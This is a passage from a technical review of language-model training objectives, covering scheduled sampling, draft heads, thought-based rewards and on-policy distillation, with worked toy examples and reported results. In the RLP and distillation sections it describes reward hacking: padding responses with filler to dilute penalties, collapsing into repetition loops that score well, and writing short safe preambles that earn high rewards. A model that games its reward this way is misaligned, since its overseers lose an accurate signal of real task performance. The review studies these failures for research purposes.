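where E is an average over the first token z, taken from real text in the second term and from the model in the third.

The third term contains P(x₂) instead of P(x₂ | z) because the model's sampled token does not influence the document. Once the real first token is hidden, the real second token is independent of the sampled one. The term is therefore lowest when the model predicts the same marginal distribution after every first token.

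If Q equals P, the first two terms are zero, but the third is positive unless the two real tokens are independent. Moving the second prediction slightly towards the marginal then lowers the total, so the true distribution does not minimize the loss. At ε = 0, the best model treats the tokens as independent. When ε is between 0 and 1, the best model lies between this one and the true distribution. Scheduled sampling is therefore not a proper loss, even though it sums ordinary logarithmic losses on real tokens.

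A perfect model of the small language would have an infinite loss, because it sometimes samples "s" when the document is "a a", and it gives "a" zero probability after "s" (derived here).

Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorizing which tokens occur at each position and ignoring the words before them. He suggests that the good captioning results may have come from stopping training before it reached the ideal solution, and from some luck in the training setup.

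Huszár's proof applies to what remains uncertain after the model has read its input, so the effect of scheduled sampling depends on the input. Bengio and colleagues also trained a network to turn sentences into grammatical parse trees. Most sentences have only one correct tree, so the real tokens are nearly independent of one another given the sentence, and scheduled sampling barely changes the ideal solution (derived here). It improved the parsing score from 86.54 to 88.08. But training entirely on the model's own tokens often produced invalid trees. Huszár's proof cannot explain that failure, which must come from the difficulty of learning from mostly wrong contexts.

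### Which first token the loss favors

If the model always samples the first token in the small language's training context, the best prediction for the second token is the marginal distribution, as for an independent second head. The loss of this prediction is 4.470 nats whether the model sampled "s" or "a". Sampling "a" does not lower the loss, even though "a" makes the second token certain in real documents, because the target does not depend on what the model sampled (derived here).

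Mixing real and sampled contexts half and half gives a less even result. Suppose the model samples "s" and "a" with their true probabilities. In half of the training cases where the context is "s", that "s" is real, and a story token always follows. In the other half, the model sampled the "s", and the real second token is a story token nine times in ten. The best prediction is the average of the two, which gives the story tokens 95% in total and "a" 5%. After "a", the same calculation gives 55% for "a" and 45% for the story tokens.

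The table shows the loss on the real second token after each sampled first token (derived here):

| Sampled first token | Probability of each story token | Probability of "a" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "s" | 0.0095 | 0.05 | 4.49 |
| "a" | 0.0045 | 0.55 | 4.92 |

Because of this difference, a gradient through sampling would make "s" more likely. Minimizing the full loss, including its effect on which token the model samples, raises the probability of "s" from 0.90 to about 0.92 (derived here). This shifts probability away from the dull pair because, after a sampled "a", the model gives another "a" a probability above one half, even though the document is still a story in nine cases out of ten.

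In general, this pull favors a first token after which the model's predictions stay close to the average of real text (derived here). Such a token can be common or carry little information about what follows. This distortion differs from a preference for text that makes its own continuation easy to predict.

The pull disappears when no gradient passes through sampling, as in Bengio and colleagues' experiments. The ordinary loss on the first token then keeps the probability of "s" at 0.9. The second prediction is still blurred, so the model writes "s a" 4.5% of the time and "a" followed by a story token 4.5% of the time. Together, these pairs that never occur in real text make up 9% of its output, half as much as with independent heads (derived here). A stop-gradient at the sampled token keeps the second token's loss from influencing which token is sampled, but the mismatch between context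 and target remains.

### Matching the network's behaviour instead of its next word

Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, accepted Huszár's criticism and stopped training the model to predict the original document after its own words. Their method runs the same recurrent network once on real text and once on text it generates. A second network, the discriminator, takes the sequence of internal states and predicts which kind of run produced it. The main network trains on two losses, the usual next-token loss on real text and a loss that is low when the discriminator classifies a generated run as real text.

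The discriminator compares distributions of runs, so a generated text does not have to match any particular document. A perfect model generates texts with the same distribution as real ones, so its internal states also have the same distribution on both. The true distribution is therefore an ideal solution of the combined loss, unlike in scheduled sampling (derived here).

Lamb and colleagues note that the method avoids approximating gradients through discrete tokens. The discriminator's signal reaches the network through its internal states, so the signal does not directly reward one word over another for its consequences. Making all the states alike could fool the discriminator, but the network needs informative states to predict real text, so the next-token loss would rise (derived here).

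While training the two networks against each other, the researchers sent the discriminator's gradient to the main network only when the discriminator's accuracy was above 75%, and stopped training the discriminator when its accuracy passed 99%. In a speech generation test, the method reduced the average distance between states in training and generation runs from 22.8 to 16.4.

The benefits for text were small. On a standard collection of news text, validation loss fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, but training took three times as long. With whole words as tokens, Lamb and colleagues found no difference from teacher forcing. They suggest that long-range dependencies matter more when a model generates text character by character.

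### Draft heads that practise on their own output

Speculative decoding creates a similar mismatch inside the draft predictor. In *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a small draft model takes as input internal states from low, middle and high layers of the full model. These states are available for drafting the first token but not the second, because the full model has not yet processed the first drafted token. The draft model uses its own previous output vector in their place.

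Earlier versions of EAGLE trained the draft model's output to resemble the full model's state. Li and colleagues found that removing this requirement made the first drafted token more accurate but greatly reduced the acceptance of the second, because the output no longer resembled anything the draft model had received as input during training. They therefore ran several draft steps during training and fed each output into the next step. In tests, the acceptance rate then stayed nearly constant as more of the input came from the draft model itself.

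With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and greedy decoding, the average number of tokens per drafting and checking cycle rose from 4.11 with EAGLE-2 to 6.23 with EAGLE-3. Training the draft model on its own output was only one cause, since EAGLE-3's draft model also took input from more of the full model's layers and was trained on more data.

Li and colleagues trained the draft model on responses written by the full model. The draft model could not change these responses. Training also left the full model's weights unchanged, so it put no pressure on the full model, which determines the final output, to produce easily drafted text. Code still gave the largest speed gains in most of the tests, which Li and colleagues attribute to its many fixed templates.

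This kind of training also avoids much of the conflict in scheduled sampling, where a sampled word can contradict the rest of the document. A vector that replaces a missing internal state does not have to imply a different text (derived here). If training passes gradients back through these vectors, it can teach one draft step to leave useful information for the next, much like pre-caching in an ordinary transformer.

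### Thoughts rewarded for predicting a document

A model can also write text that is not part of the document, such as a short piece of reasoning before the next real word. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a "thought" after every token of ordinary web text. The model then predicted the next few real tokens by combining its predictions with and without the thought, and a small extra network set the weight given to each.

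For each position, the method generates several thoughts and compares how well they predict the same real tokens. If c is a thought, its reward is

r(c) = log p(real tokens | text, c) − the corresponding value averaged over the thoughts.

The REINFORCE algorithm multiplies this reward by the gradient of the log-probability of writing the thought, which makes useful thoughts more likely. This is a gradient through sampling. Zelikman and colleagues left out negative rewards because doing so made training more stable, though they acknowledge that it may introduce some bias.

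The reward covers several future tokens because the next word often depends on phrasing, while the words after it reveal more of the meaning. The researchers considered sampling the words between the thought and the later targets, but decided against it because it would train the model "to partially disregard its preceding tokens". They used the words from the real text instead, which avoids the problem in Huszár's proof.

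The fixed target prevents a thought from earning a reward just by making the model confident. In the small language, a thought might shift the first prediction to 99% "a". Since nine in ten documents begin with "s", the average loss on that token would rise from 0.325 to 4.146 nats (derived here). No thought can lower a perfect model's loss on average, because it adds no information about the document beyond the context. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect thoughts to help real models by splitting a difficult computation into smaller steps.

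They tested the method by training Mistral 7B on web pages rich in mathematics. Without any training on the test tasks, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. On ordinary text, the average token became barely easier to predict, and the improvement was mostly on difficult tokens.

A thought can be useful without being a plan. In one example from the paper, the model began to write out a chemical equation, which helped it predict a passage about heating magnesium. In another, it guessed the next phrase in slightly different words. Both thoughts can earn the same kind of reward. Zelikman and colleagues note that nothing ensures that a thought accurately describes the model's internal processing.

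Generating a thought at every token is also slow. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) therefore trains the model in stages. It finally uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to return the model to ordinary next-token prediction without written thoughts.

### Reasoning as part of pretraining

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought for improving the prediction of one real token compared with a version of the model that writes no thought:

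r(c) = log p(xₜ | text, c) − log p̄(xₜ | text).

The comparison model p̄ is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the main model. The gradient reaches only the probabilities of the thought tokens, and the training has no separate next-token loss. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose slow updates partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the intended task. For example, a model could earn a higher reward if its predictions without a thought got worse.

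However, the comparison cancels out of the published update. For each context, the algorithm generates several thoughts and subtracts their average reward from each thought's reward. The term log p̄(xₜ | text) is the same for all of them, so the subtraction removes it (derived here). Instead, requiring every thought to predict the same real token protects the training.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the average score across math and science tests was 30.3% before this training and 36.0% after it. Ordinary continued training on the same text reached 30.9%. Most of the difference came from the science tests, where ordinary training lowered the average from 34.5% to 32.0% and the new method raised it to 39.7%. On the math tests, the two methods were much closer, at 30.8% and 31.7%.

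*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token. The target still comes from real text, but a reward that counts only correct guesses is not a proper scoring rule. Averaged over the model's guesses, the reward equals the probability the model gives the real token. It would therefore train a model of the small language to guess "s" every time, as would a loss of one minus that probability (derived here).

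### Reasoning scored by a real answer

The same choice between rewards arises when the target is a whole answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared rewards equal to the probability of a reference answer with rewards equal to the logarithm of that probability. On math problems with short answers, both worked about as well as or better than rewarding sampled answers for being correct. But the logarithmic reward gave much better probabilities for the reference answers, as its connection to the ordinary training loss would suggest.

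For long answers, the plain probability is usually too small to be a useful signal. Even if a model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer's probability is below one in a billion. The logarithm of that probability is about −21, which can still be used to distinguish better reasoning from worse (derived here). In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' tests on long answers, training with the plain probability made no progress, while training with the logarithm matched ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning.

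It did so mostly by eliminating the reasoning. In every test with the logarithmic reward, the model's reasoning shortened at the start of training. It later grew longer again on short-answer problems but stayed very short on long-answer ones. Rewards for length and penalties for moving too far from the original model preserved the reasoning but made results worse. Training against a real target thus does not reward reasoning that fails to improve the prediction.

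The logarithm can also penalize a sensible plan. Suppose a model reasoning in the small language chooses between "s" and "a" in the true proportions, then gives the chosen token a probability of 0.99. The text it writes has almost exactly the right distribution. But the chosen token differs from the one in the real document 18% of the time, so the average loss on the first token is 0.84 nats, compared with 0.325 if the reasoning leaves the choice open (derived here). The loss is higher because the model is graded against the document's one continuation and gets no credit for a different one that would have been equally good.

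JEPO, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduces this penalty by averaging the answer's probability over several pieces of reasoning before taking the logarithm. With enough samples, the loss in this example returns to 0.325 nats. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used four samples per question, which would remove only part of the penalty.

The model that scores the answer matters too. *GeneralThinker* (2026) keeps the model's reasoning, replaces its final answer with the correct one, and uses the current model's log-probability for that answer as the reward. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a frozen copy of the original model and gives it the reasoning without the question. The reasoning then has to contain everything needed to predict the answer.

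Viteri and colleagues' method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.64% to 35.71%. In a separate test with sums of 15 numbers, up to 90% of the reasoning texts stated the correct answer. Stating it is useful if the model has worked out the sum, but the reward does not require the text to show how. The reasoning also helped a different model, Llama 2, predict the answers, so its usefulness was not limited to Mistral.

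## Why scoring a model's own output favours predictable text

If the loss scores text that a model wrote itself, the model can make that text easier to predict by writing something dull, which it cannot do when the target is real text. In a 2024 online discussion, one participant suggested letting a model write several tokens, each conditioned on its own earlier ones, and judging them together. Another objected that this would reward a first token that makes the rest easy to predict, and gave an example using davinci-002, an older OpenAI model.

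Given the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a", the model wrote a 32-token continuation about a little girl with a special gift, which had a total log-probability of −35.3 nats. Repeating "a" 32 times scored −23.5, making that string about 130,000 times as probable as the story. The first three repetitions contributed −18.6 nats, but the other 29 contributed only about −0.17 each, because the model assigns high probability to another repetition after a row of identical words. The story's tokens averaged −1.1 nats each (comparisons derived here).

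The first participant replied that the real text would not change, so a model that predicted a row of "a"s would be wrong. The critic still thought that the exact row of "a"s was more probable than the exact story, but conceded that the objection had assumed a different method, which selects the most probable outputs. The critic imagined 10,000 repetitive continuations with an average probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and about 10¹⁶ ordinary ones with an average of 10⁻¹⁶. A random sample would be repetitive one time in a million, but the 10,000 most probable continuations would all be repetitive.

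Both were right, but about different losses, because "judging the tokens together" could mean comparing them with a real document, using a model to score their probability, or keeping only the most probable ones.

### Four objectives on the small language

In the small language, nine in ten documents are stories and the rest are "a a". Suppose that a model writes pairs with probabilities Q, and that a frozen reference model knows the true probabilities P. The table gives the average score of several ways of writing. Training would raise the two log-probabilities or lower the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of log Q − log P over the model's own output. (All results for the small language in this section are derived here.)

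| What the model writes | Log-probability under the reference | Log-probability under the model itself | Reverse KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in their true proportions | −4.470 | −4.470 | 0 |
| Always "a a" | −2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |
| Always the same story pair | −4.711 | 0 | 4.711 |
| "s" with all 100 story tokens equally often | −4.711 | −4.605 | 0.105 |
| Always "s a" | −∞ | 0 | ∞ |

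If the reference's log-probability is the only reward, the best model always writes "a a". Each pair has a fixed score, so mixing in a pair with a lower score can only reduce the average. Choosing "a" instead of "s" lowers the first token's log-probability by 2.197 nats but raises the second's by 4.605. This steering requires a gradient through sampling. If training rewarded each token only for its own log-probability, the first token would be "s".

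Rewarding the model's own log-probability is the same as minimizing its entropy. Any output the model is certain of gets the best possible score, zero, even "s a", which never occurs in real text. But if the model starts from the true proportions, the first training steps raise the probability of "a", because "a a" is already the most likely pair.

This pressure also depends on the gradient through sampling. Suppose a developer instead treats the model's samples as if they were real documents and applies the ordinary next-token loss. The average gradient is then zero:

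Σ Q(y) · ∇ log Q(y) = ∇ Σ Q(y) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible outputs y. The model already gives its own samples the right probabilities, so on average there is nothing to correct.

Variety can still disappear by chance. If the model repeatedly learns the exact frequencies in a finite batch of its own samples, any pair missing from one batch never returns. Eventually only one pair is left. Each pair's chance of being the last one equals its original probability, which is 0.1 for "a a" and 0.009 for any particular story pair. This training therefore narrows the output without favouring predictable text.

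Selecting the more probable samples gives predictable text such as "a a" an advantage. Suppose the program draws a large batch of samples, keeps the more probable half, and trains the model to reproduce them. The share of "a a" doubles each round, from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%, and then reaches 100%. No gradient passes through sampling here, but discarding the less probable samples has a similar effect.

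Selection can only favour outputs that the model samples, though. By the critic's figures, a batch of 1,000 continuations has about a 0.1% chance of containing a repetitive one. A search for the most probable continuation could find "a a a" at once, while training on selected samples might go through many batches before a repetitive continuation appeared and could be reinforced.

Reverse KL divergence has a different optimum because its log Q term penalizes certainty. This penalty exactly balances the reward for text that is probable under the reference distribution P, so the divergence is zero only when Q equals P. At that optimum, a model that can represent the full distribution writes "a a" 10% of the time, matching that text's probability under P.

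Independent heads cannot represent that distribution. If the first head sometimes picks "s" and sometimes "a", any token from the second head will be impossible after one of them, which makes the divergence infinite. The heads can avoid this by always producing "a a", at a divergence of 2.303, or by always producing "s" first and keeping all 100 story tokens for the second position, at 0.105. The second solution has a much lower divergence because the story pairs together are nine times as probable as "a a", even though "a a" is the most probable single pair. This solution leaves out a tenth of real documents but never produces an impossible pair, whereas independent heads trained on real text do so 18% of the time.

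In reinforcement learning, developers often add a KL penalty to keep a model close to its original version. This penalty limits the drift towards predictable text but does not prevent it. If the reward is the original model's log-probability and the penalty has the same weight, the best model writes each text with probability proportional to the square of its original probability. In the small language, "a a" then makes up 55% of the output.

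### Labels from a teacher that reads the student's block

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also score the model's own output, but in a way that avoids the steering incentive. They begin with two copies of a finished model. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen, while the other, the student, goes through the following steps:

1. The program takes real text up to some point and adds k − 1 mask tokens, with k chosen at random from 2 to 16.
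2. The student computes k distributions in one pass, and the program takes the most likely token from each.
3. The program replaces the masks with the student's tokens and runs the teacher on the result. At each position, the teacher's context is the real text and the student's earlier tokens. The teacher's most likely next token becomes the label.
4. Training raises the probability that the student gives to each label.

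With x for the real text, ŷ for the student's tokens and ȳ for the labels, the calculation is

ȳⱼ = argmax P_teacher(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁),

L = −Σⱼ log P_student(ȳⱼ | x),

where argmax means the most likely token. The formula printed in the paper is less clear. Read literally, it gives a signal only when the student's whole block already matches the teacher's choices, so it could not correct a mistake. The paper's text, however, describes those choices as the labels.

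Suppose the student continues "The zookeeper fed the" with "panda meat". After "panda", the teacher's most likely next word is "bamboo", which becomes the second label. If the student had written "lion meat", the second label would have been "meat". Unlike a target from a real document, the teacher's label always fits the animal in the student's output.

The student learns to predict each label, but it gets no credit for choosing a first token that leads to easier labels later. This is because its tokens are fixed input by the time the teacher processes them, and no gradient passes through the teacher or through the choice of tokens. The paper nevertheless describes the objective as inspired by reinforcement learning and calls the teacher's feedback a reward.

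In the small language, the first label is always "s", because the teacher gives it a probability of 0.9. If the student writes "a" first, the second label is "a", which may be very easy to predict, but the first label is still "s". Once the student learns to write "s", the second label is whichever story token the teacher gives a slightly higher probability than the others. In longer blocks too, each label is fixed once the earlier tokens are correct, so the only zero-loss solution is the text the teacher would write by greedy decoding.

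This solution has zero entropy, but it is not the dull pair. Greedy decoding chooses "s" because it is the more likely first token, even though "a a" is the more likely pair. The loss therefore removes variety without rewarding a token for making later ones predictable. If the teacher's greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, the student will learn to produce it too.

Some coordination within a block is still possible. The student's later masks can attend to its earlier ones, so the loss on a later token can train an earlier state to store information about which token that state will produce, a form of pre-caching. In the zookeeper example, the state that produces "panda" could store the choice of animal for the next position to use.

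Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried a soft version, which uses the teacher's full probabilities as labels. In the small language, the first distribution would stay at 0.9 for "s" and 0.1 for "a". The second would contain only story tokens, because the student's most likely first token is "s". Sampling from both would produce "a" followed by a story token 10% of the time. Single-token labels avoid this problem because they give each position only one target, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that these labels gave the best overall results.

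### Speed, accuracy and variety

The trained student's tokens can still clash where it is unsure. In an early experiment, the researchers found that blocks the student was confident about were also more probable under the teacher, so they used the student's confidence to decide how many tokens to keep. The program accepts tokens from left to right while the student gives each one a probability above a threshold, then starts a new pass.

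The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school math problems. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the average number of tokens per pass:

| Method | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy (%) | Qwen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.5 | 1 | 75.4 | 1 |
| After training, one token at a time | 66.0 | 1 | 89.1 | 1 |
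| Threshold of 99% | 66.0 | 2.1 | 87.6 | 2.2 |
| Threshold of 90% | 64.1 | 3.3 | 83.6 | 3.1 |
| Threshold of 60% | 46.6 | 6.1 | 58.8 | 4.6 |
| Always three tokens | 53.0 | 3 | 61.6 | 3 |

At a threshold of 90%, both models wrote slightly more than three tokens per pass. Compared with writing one token at a time, the Llama model lost 1.9 percentage points and the Qwen model lost 5.5, which is more than the "less than 5%" in the paper's abstract. Always accepting three tokens gave far worse results at about the same speed. The models could predict many easy tokens together but needed separate passes for the difficult ones.

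The comparison with the original models is harder to interpret because the training data closely resembled the test. The Qwen model became much better at these problems, so comparing it with the original would hide how much parallel prediction hurt its performance. On an instruction-following test, the Llama model's score fell from 55.1% to 42.5% even when it wrote one token at a time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute such losses to further training of highly tuned models on a small dataset.

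Gains were smaller on text that can be worded in many ways. With the same 90% threshold, the Llama model generated 2.1 tokens per pass on news summaries and the Qwen model only 1.4. Tokens per pass can overstate the real speed because the adaptive method computes up to 16 predictions and discards most of them. In the researchers' prototype, the method lost much of its advantage when a server handled many requests at once.

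Scoring the student's own block helped, largely because the teacher responded to what the student had just written, and it helped most in long blocks. In one comparison, the original model wrote complete solutions before training, and the student learned to predict those fixed solutions several tokens at a time. At a threshold of 90%, the resulting Llama model scored 62.2% with 2.9 tokens per pass, slightly worse than the main version on both measures. The gap was larger when the program always accepted five tokens. The model trained on fixed solutions then scored 29.3%, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on labels that responded to the student's block. Training on the original dataset's solutions was slightly worse than training on the model's own.

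Long blocks sometimes ended in repeated tokens. The researchers suspected that the student could not distinguish neighbouring positions, so they gave each mask its own token, but this made no meaningful difference.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe zero entropy as the goal of their training, since a fully certain model could write many more tokens per pass without clashes. They cite earlier studies in which reducing a model's entropy improved its reasoning. That makes sense for a math problem with one correct answer, where variety has little value. But they acknowledge that this goal conflicts with modelling natural text, which is highly varied.

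They suggest two ways to restore variety. One is to sample whenever the program accepts only one token. This can work only while training is incomplete, because an ideal student gives the label a probability of one, so sampling always returns the label. The other is to give the model a source of randomness, as Parallel Token Prediction does, but the label would also have to depend on the random numbers. If the label is always the teacher's most likely token, the student will learn to ignore the random numbers (derived here).

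### Extra heads in reinforcement learning

A developer might instead keep the main model's usual way of writing and train only the extra heads on text the model has written. With a stop-gradient between the trunk and the heads, the heads learn to draft the main model's text and the main model does not change. Without the stop-gradient, the heads' loss also trains the trunk to prepare for what the model will write next, but it does not reward steering toward predictable text unless the training signal reaches the choice of tokens.

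Reinforcement learning provides such a signal. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines it with extra prediction modules like those in DeepSeek-V3. The method builds on PPO, a standard algorithm in which a model writes solutions and training makes the tokens of better-than-expected solutions more likely. For each token, PPO computes the ratio r of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. If r moves too far from 1 in the rewarded direction, PPO stops pushing the token's probability further, which is called clipping.

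Xu and colleagues replace this ratio with a combination of ratios for K consecutive tokens:

R = exp(β₁ · log r₁ + … + β_K · log r_K),

where the weights β add up to 1. The main model supplies the first ratio, and the extra modules supply the others. The algorithm multiplies R by the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse than expected the solution was. The reward still comes from the task, so a dull passage gains nothing from being easy for the modules to predict.

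The best results came when the modules contributed about 10 to 20% of the signal. In the best setting of one search, with five tokens, the four modules' weights added up to about 18% (calculated for this report). Larger weights made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to errors in the modules' predictions.

On HumanEval, the share of programming problems solved rose from 39.0% with PPO to 40.3% with the combined ratio for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, from 59.8% to 64.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 80.5% to 84.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gains are about two, seven and six additional solutions (derived here). The combined ratio also varied less during training and needed less clipping. Part of this may be arithmetic, because a weighted average of several log-ratios usually varies less than a single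 one (derived here).

It is unclear how much of the modules' gradient reaches the trunk. The researchers first train the modules for about 12 minutes with the main model frozen. An appendix says the main model receives no gradient during fine-tuning with the new method, but refers to a diagram of this initial stage. The main model must change at some point, because it outperforms the PPO baseline even though the researchers remove the modules before testing.

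The modules could influence the main model even if their gradients stopped before the trunk. The gradient of R is R · (β₁ · ∇ log r₁ + … + β_K · ∇ log r_K). Blocking the modules' gradients would remove every term after the first, but the later ratios would still affect the size of R and whether the algorithm clips it (derived here). The modules would then change how strongly training reinforces a token, but they would not train the trunk to prepare for later ones.

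Xu and colleagues also found that the modules' predictions improved during reinforcement learning, as measured by how highly the main model ranked the tokens the modules predicted. The modules may have learned from the new text, but the text may also have become easier to predict. This measurement does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Making the main model easier to draft for

A different experiment shows what can happen when the main model adapts to its draft heads. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models from scratch on real web text with heads like DeepSeek-V3's. Besides using the usual loss, they trained each head to match the main model's probabilities for the same token. To save memory, the researchers compared only the 10,000 tokens with the highest probabilities under the main model, out of a vocabulary of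 122,880.

A stop-gradient on the main model's probabilities prevented the head's loss from directly changing the main model's predictions to resemble the head's, though the loss could still train the trunk to provide useful information. With one extra head on a 2-billion-parameter model, the matching loss raised the share of drafts accepted by about 3 percentage points, to 90.06%. The main model's average accuracy on seven tests was 11.68% with the matching loss and 11.28% without it.

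When Zhao and colleagues removed the stop-gradient, acceptance rose further, to 94.34%, but the main model's average accuracy fell to 10.19% and its loss on text rose by 0.079. Most of the decline in the average came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where accuracy fell from 37.08% to 30.42%. Training could now change both the main model and the small head, so the main model could improve agreement by giving up distinctions that the small head could not reproduce (this report's interpretation).

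In this experiment, the model was still predicting real text, so it could not raise the acceptance rate by writing something simpler. It could if reinforcement learning rewarded accepted drafts of its own text. What it learned would then depend on the rule for accepting a draft.

In the small language, suppose the main model writes "a" first with probability q, and an ideal independent head drafts the second token. Under the exact rule for speculative sampling, the draft is accepted with probability (1 − q)² + q², which is 82% at the true value of q = 0.1 and rises as q falls. At q = 0, every draft passes even though the model still writes all 100 stories equally often, because the exact rule measures how closely the head's distribution matches the main model's, not how certain either one is. Starting from the true distribution, the reward would therefore train the model to stop writing the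 dull pair.

The result is the opposite under a simpler rule, where the head always drafts its most likely token and the program accepts the draft only if the main model samples the same one. At the true probabilities, the head drafts "a", so the chance of acceptance equals q. That chance rises from 10% to 100% if the model learns to write "a a" every time. Rewarding the head for a low loss would have the same effect, because the same change lowers its best possible loss on the second token from 4.470 nats to zero.

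An ideal chained module removes the incentive under the exact rule, because the program accepts all of the module's drafts whatever the model writes. Under the simpler rule, the chance of acceptance is 1% after "s" and 100% after "a", and the reward again favours "a".

Real draft heads are much smaller than their main models and never match them perfectly. A reward for accepted drafts would therefore favour text that a small head can model well, such as fixed phrases and templates, even under the exact rule (derived here). The loss of accuracy without a stop-gradient suggests that a main model can adapt to its head in this way. But neither Zhao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues rewarded a model for writing text that its own heads could draft, so their experiments do not show how strong this effect would be.

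## Repetition and loss of variety in practice

In the small language, a loss on a model's own text can favour the repetitive pair "a a" if training credits each token with what follows it. Real models trained on their own output sometimes write the same line hundreds of times, but experiments from 2026 suggest that the same incentive explains only part of this repetition. In several of them, training first made the model less able to stop writing, and a model that can't stop tends to repeat itself.

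### Why loops continue

Researchers first encountered the problem in programs that search for the most probable text. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne searched a translation model exhaustively and found that for more than half of the test sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Each added word multiplies the probability by a number below one. A 20-word translation with a probability of 0.7 per word has a total probability of about 0.0008, which is lower than that of an empty translation at 0.001 (derived here). In the same year, Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for probable continuations made GPT-2 repeat itself, whereas people regularly write words to which the model gives a low probability. Jin Xu and colleagues showed in 2022 that each time a sentence recurs in the context, the model gives a higher probability to the next recurrence.

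Newer models still fall into loops in long mathematical answers, even when each token is sampled. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found loops in 16.8% of a small model's responses before further training. They also varied how many times a repeating passage appeared in the context and compared the small model's predictions for the same following tokens with those of a stronger model. Sixteen repetitions made the divergence between the models 63 times smaller and also reduced the stronger model's uncertainty. When the stronger model continued the small model's loops with its most likely tokens, it kept the pattern going in 93% of cases.

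This prediction is reasonable, because a line that has already appeared sixteen times in a row in a real document will probably appear again. It becomes a problem when a developer uses it to judge whether the line should have been there.

### Collapse in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation uses predictions in this way. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model computes the probability of each token in it. In the usual version, the score of token yₜ is

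Aₜ = log P_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt. Training makes a token more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. On average, this lowers the reverse KL divergence at each position the student reaches. According to Yu and colleagues, the method has become a standard part of training for open models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

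In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) followed three student-teacher pairs through this training on math problems. At first, accuracy rose and almost no responses were repetitive. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly all responses began to hit the length limit, and the share that ended in highly repetitive text jumped from almost zero to between 30 and 60%. They measured repetition by how well the last 10,000 characters of a response compressed. Accuracy on separate test problems fell sharply at the same point as repetition jumped.

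In *SimpleOPD*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) saw length, truncation and repetition grow together when they distilled a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens. In one response, the student reached the correct answer and then repeated the same self-check 972 times. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reports a late collapse in a run with a purely "mode-seeking" loss, a term often used for reverse KL. About fifty steps after the run's best contest score, over 99% of its contest responses hit the limit of 27,648 tokens, and repetition made up 56% of their tokens. But the original student had already hit that limit on 97% of its attempts at one contest, so long responses alone don't prove that training caused the collapse.

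### What the score rewards inside a loop

Luo and colleagues argue that the loss itself favours repetition. In their runs, repeated tokens scored higher than other tokens throughout training, and about four to nine times as high after the collapse.

For example, suppose a student in a loop gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.9, while the teacher gives it 0.99. The repeated token scores log(0.99/0.9) = 0.095, and leaving the loop scores log(0.01/0.1) = −2.303. Training therefore raises the probability of repeating until it reaches the teacher's 0.99. The loop would then last about a hundred tokens instead of about ten (derived here).

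This update rewards repetition only once the student is in a loop. Each score changes only the probability of its own token, so the student gets no credit for entering a loop where later tokens will score well. The exact gradient of the divergence between whole responses would include that credit. An imperfect student could then gain by stopping early, or by entering a loop where its mismatch with the teacher almost vanishes (derived here). Luo's and Yu's groups both used the simpler update, so this incentive to stop early or enter a loop can't explain their results.

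Luo and colleagues' explanation for the sudden collapse also depends on which contexts the student reaches. When loops are rare, their high scores barely affect training. As the student generates more loops, they make up more of its training data, and the updates make them even more common.

Their remedy combines a reference KL penalty, which keeps the student close to its original version, with complete, checked solutions from a fixed dataset, so that some of the training text always ends properly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the penalty alone raised average accuracy on six math tests from 28.0% to 29.7%. Adding the solutions raised it to 35.7%. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote these solutions, so they may have helped by teaching mathematics as well as by preventing loops. Ordinary training on the full set of solutions, without distillation, reached 31.9%.

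### Padding and early stopping

How training averages the scores may also matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, note that filler can dilute a penalty. Suppose a wrong solution of 500 tokens has a total score of −100, or −0.2 per token. Adding 1,500 filler tokens that score about zero brings the average to about −0.05 (derived here). In one of their runs, responses grew to the length limit and accuracy fell while the average score kept rising.

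Responses can instead become shorter when their openings score better than the rest. A student may write a safe preamble such as "We are given the problem" and then stop before the difficult part. Late in another run, Wang and colleagues' student wrote only extremely short, safe responses, which earned high scores.

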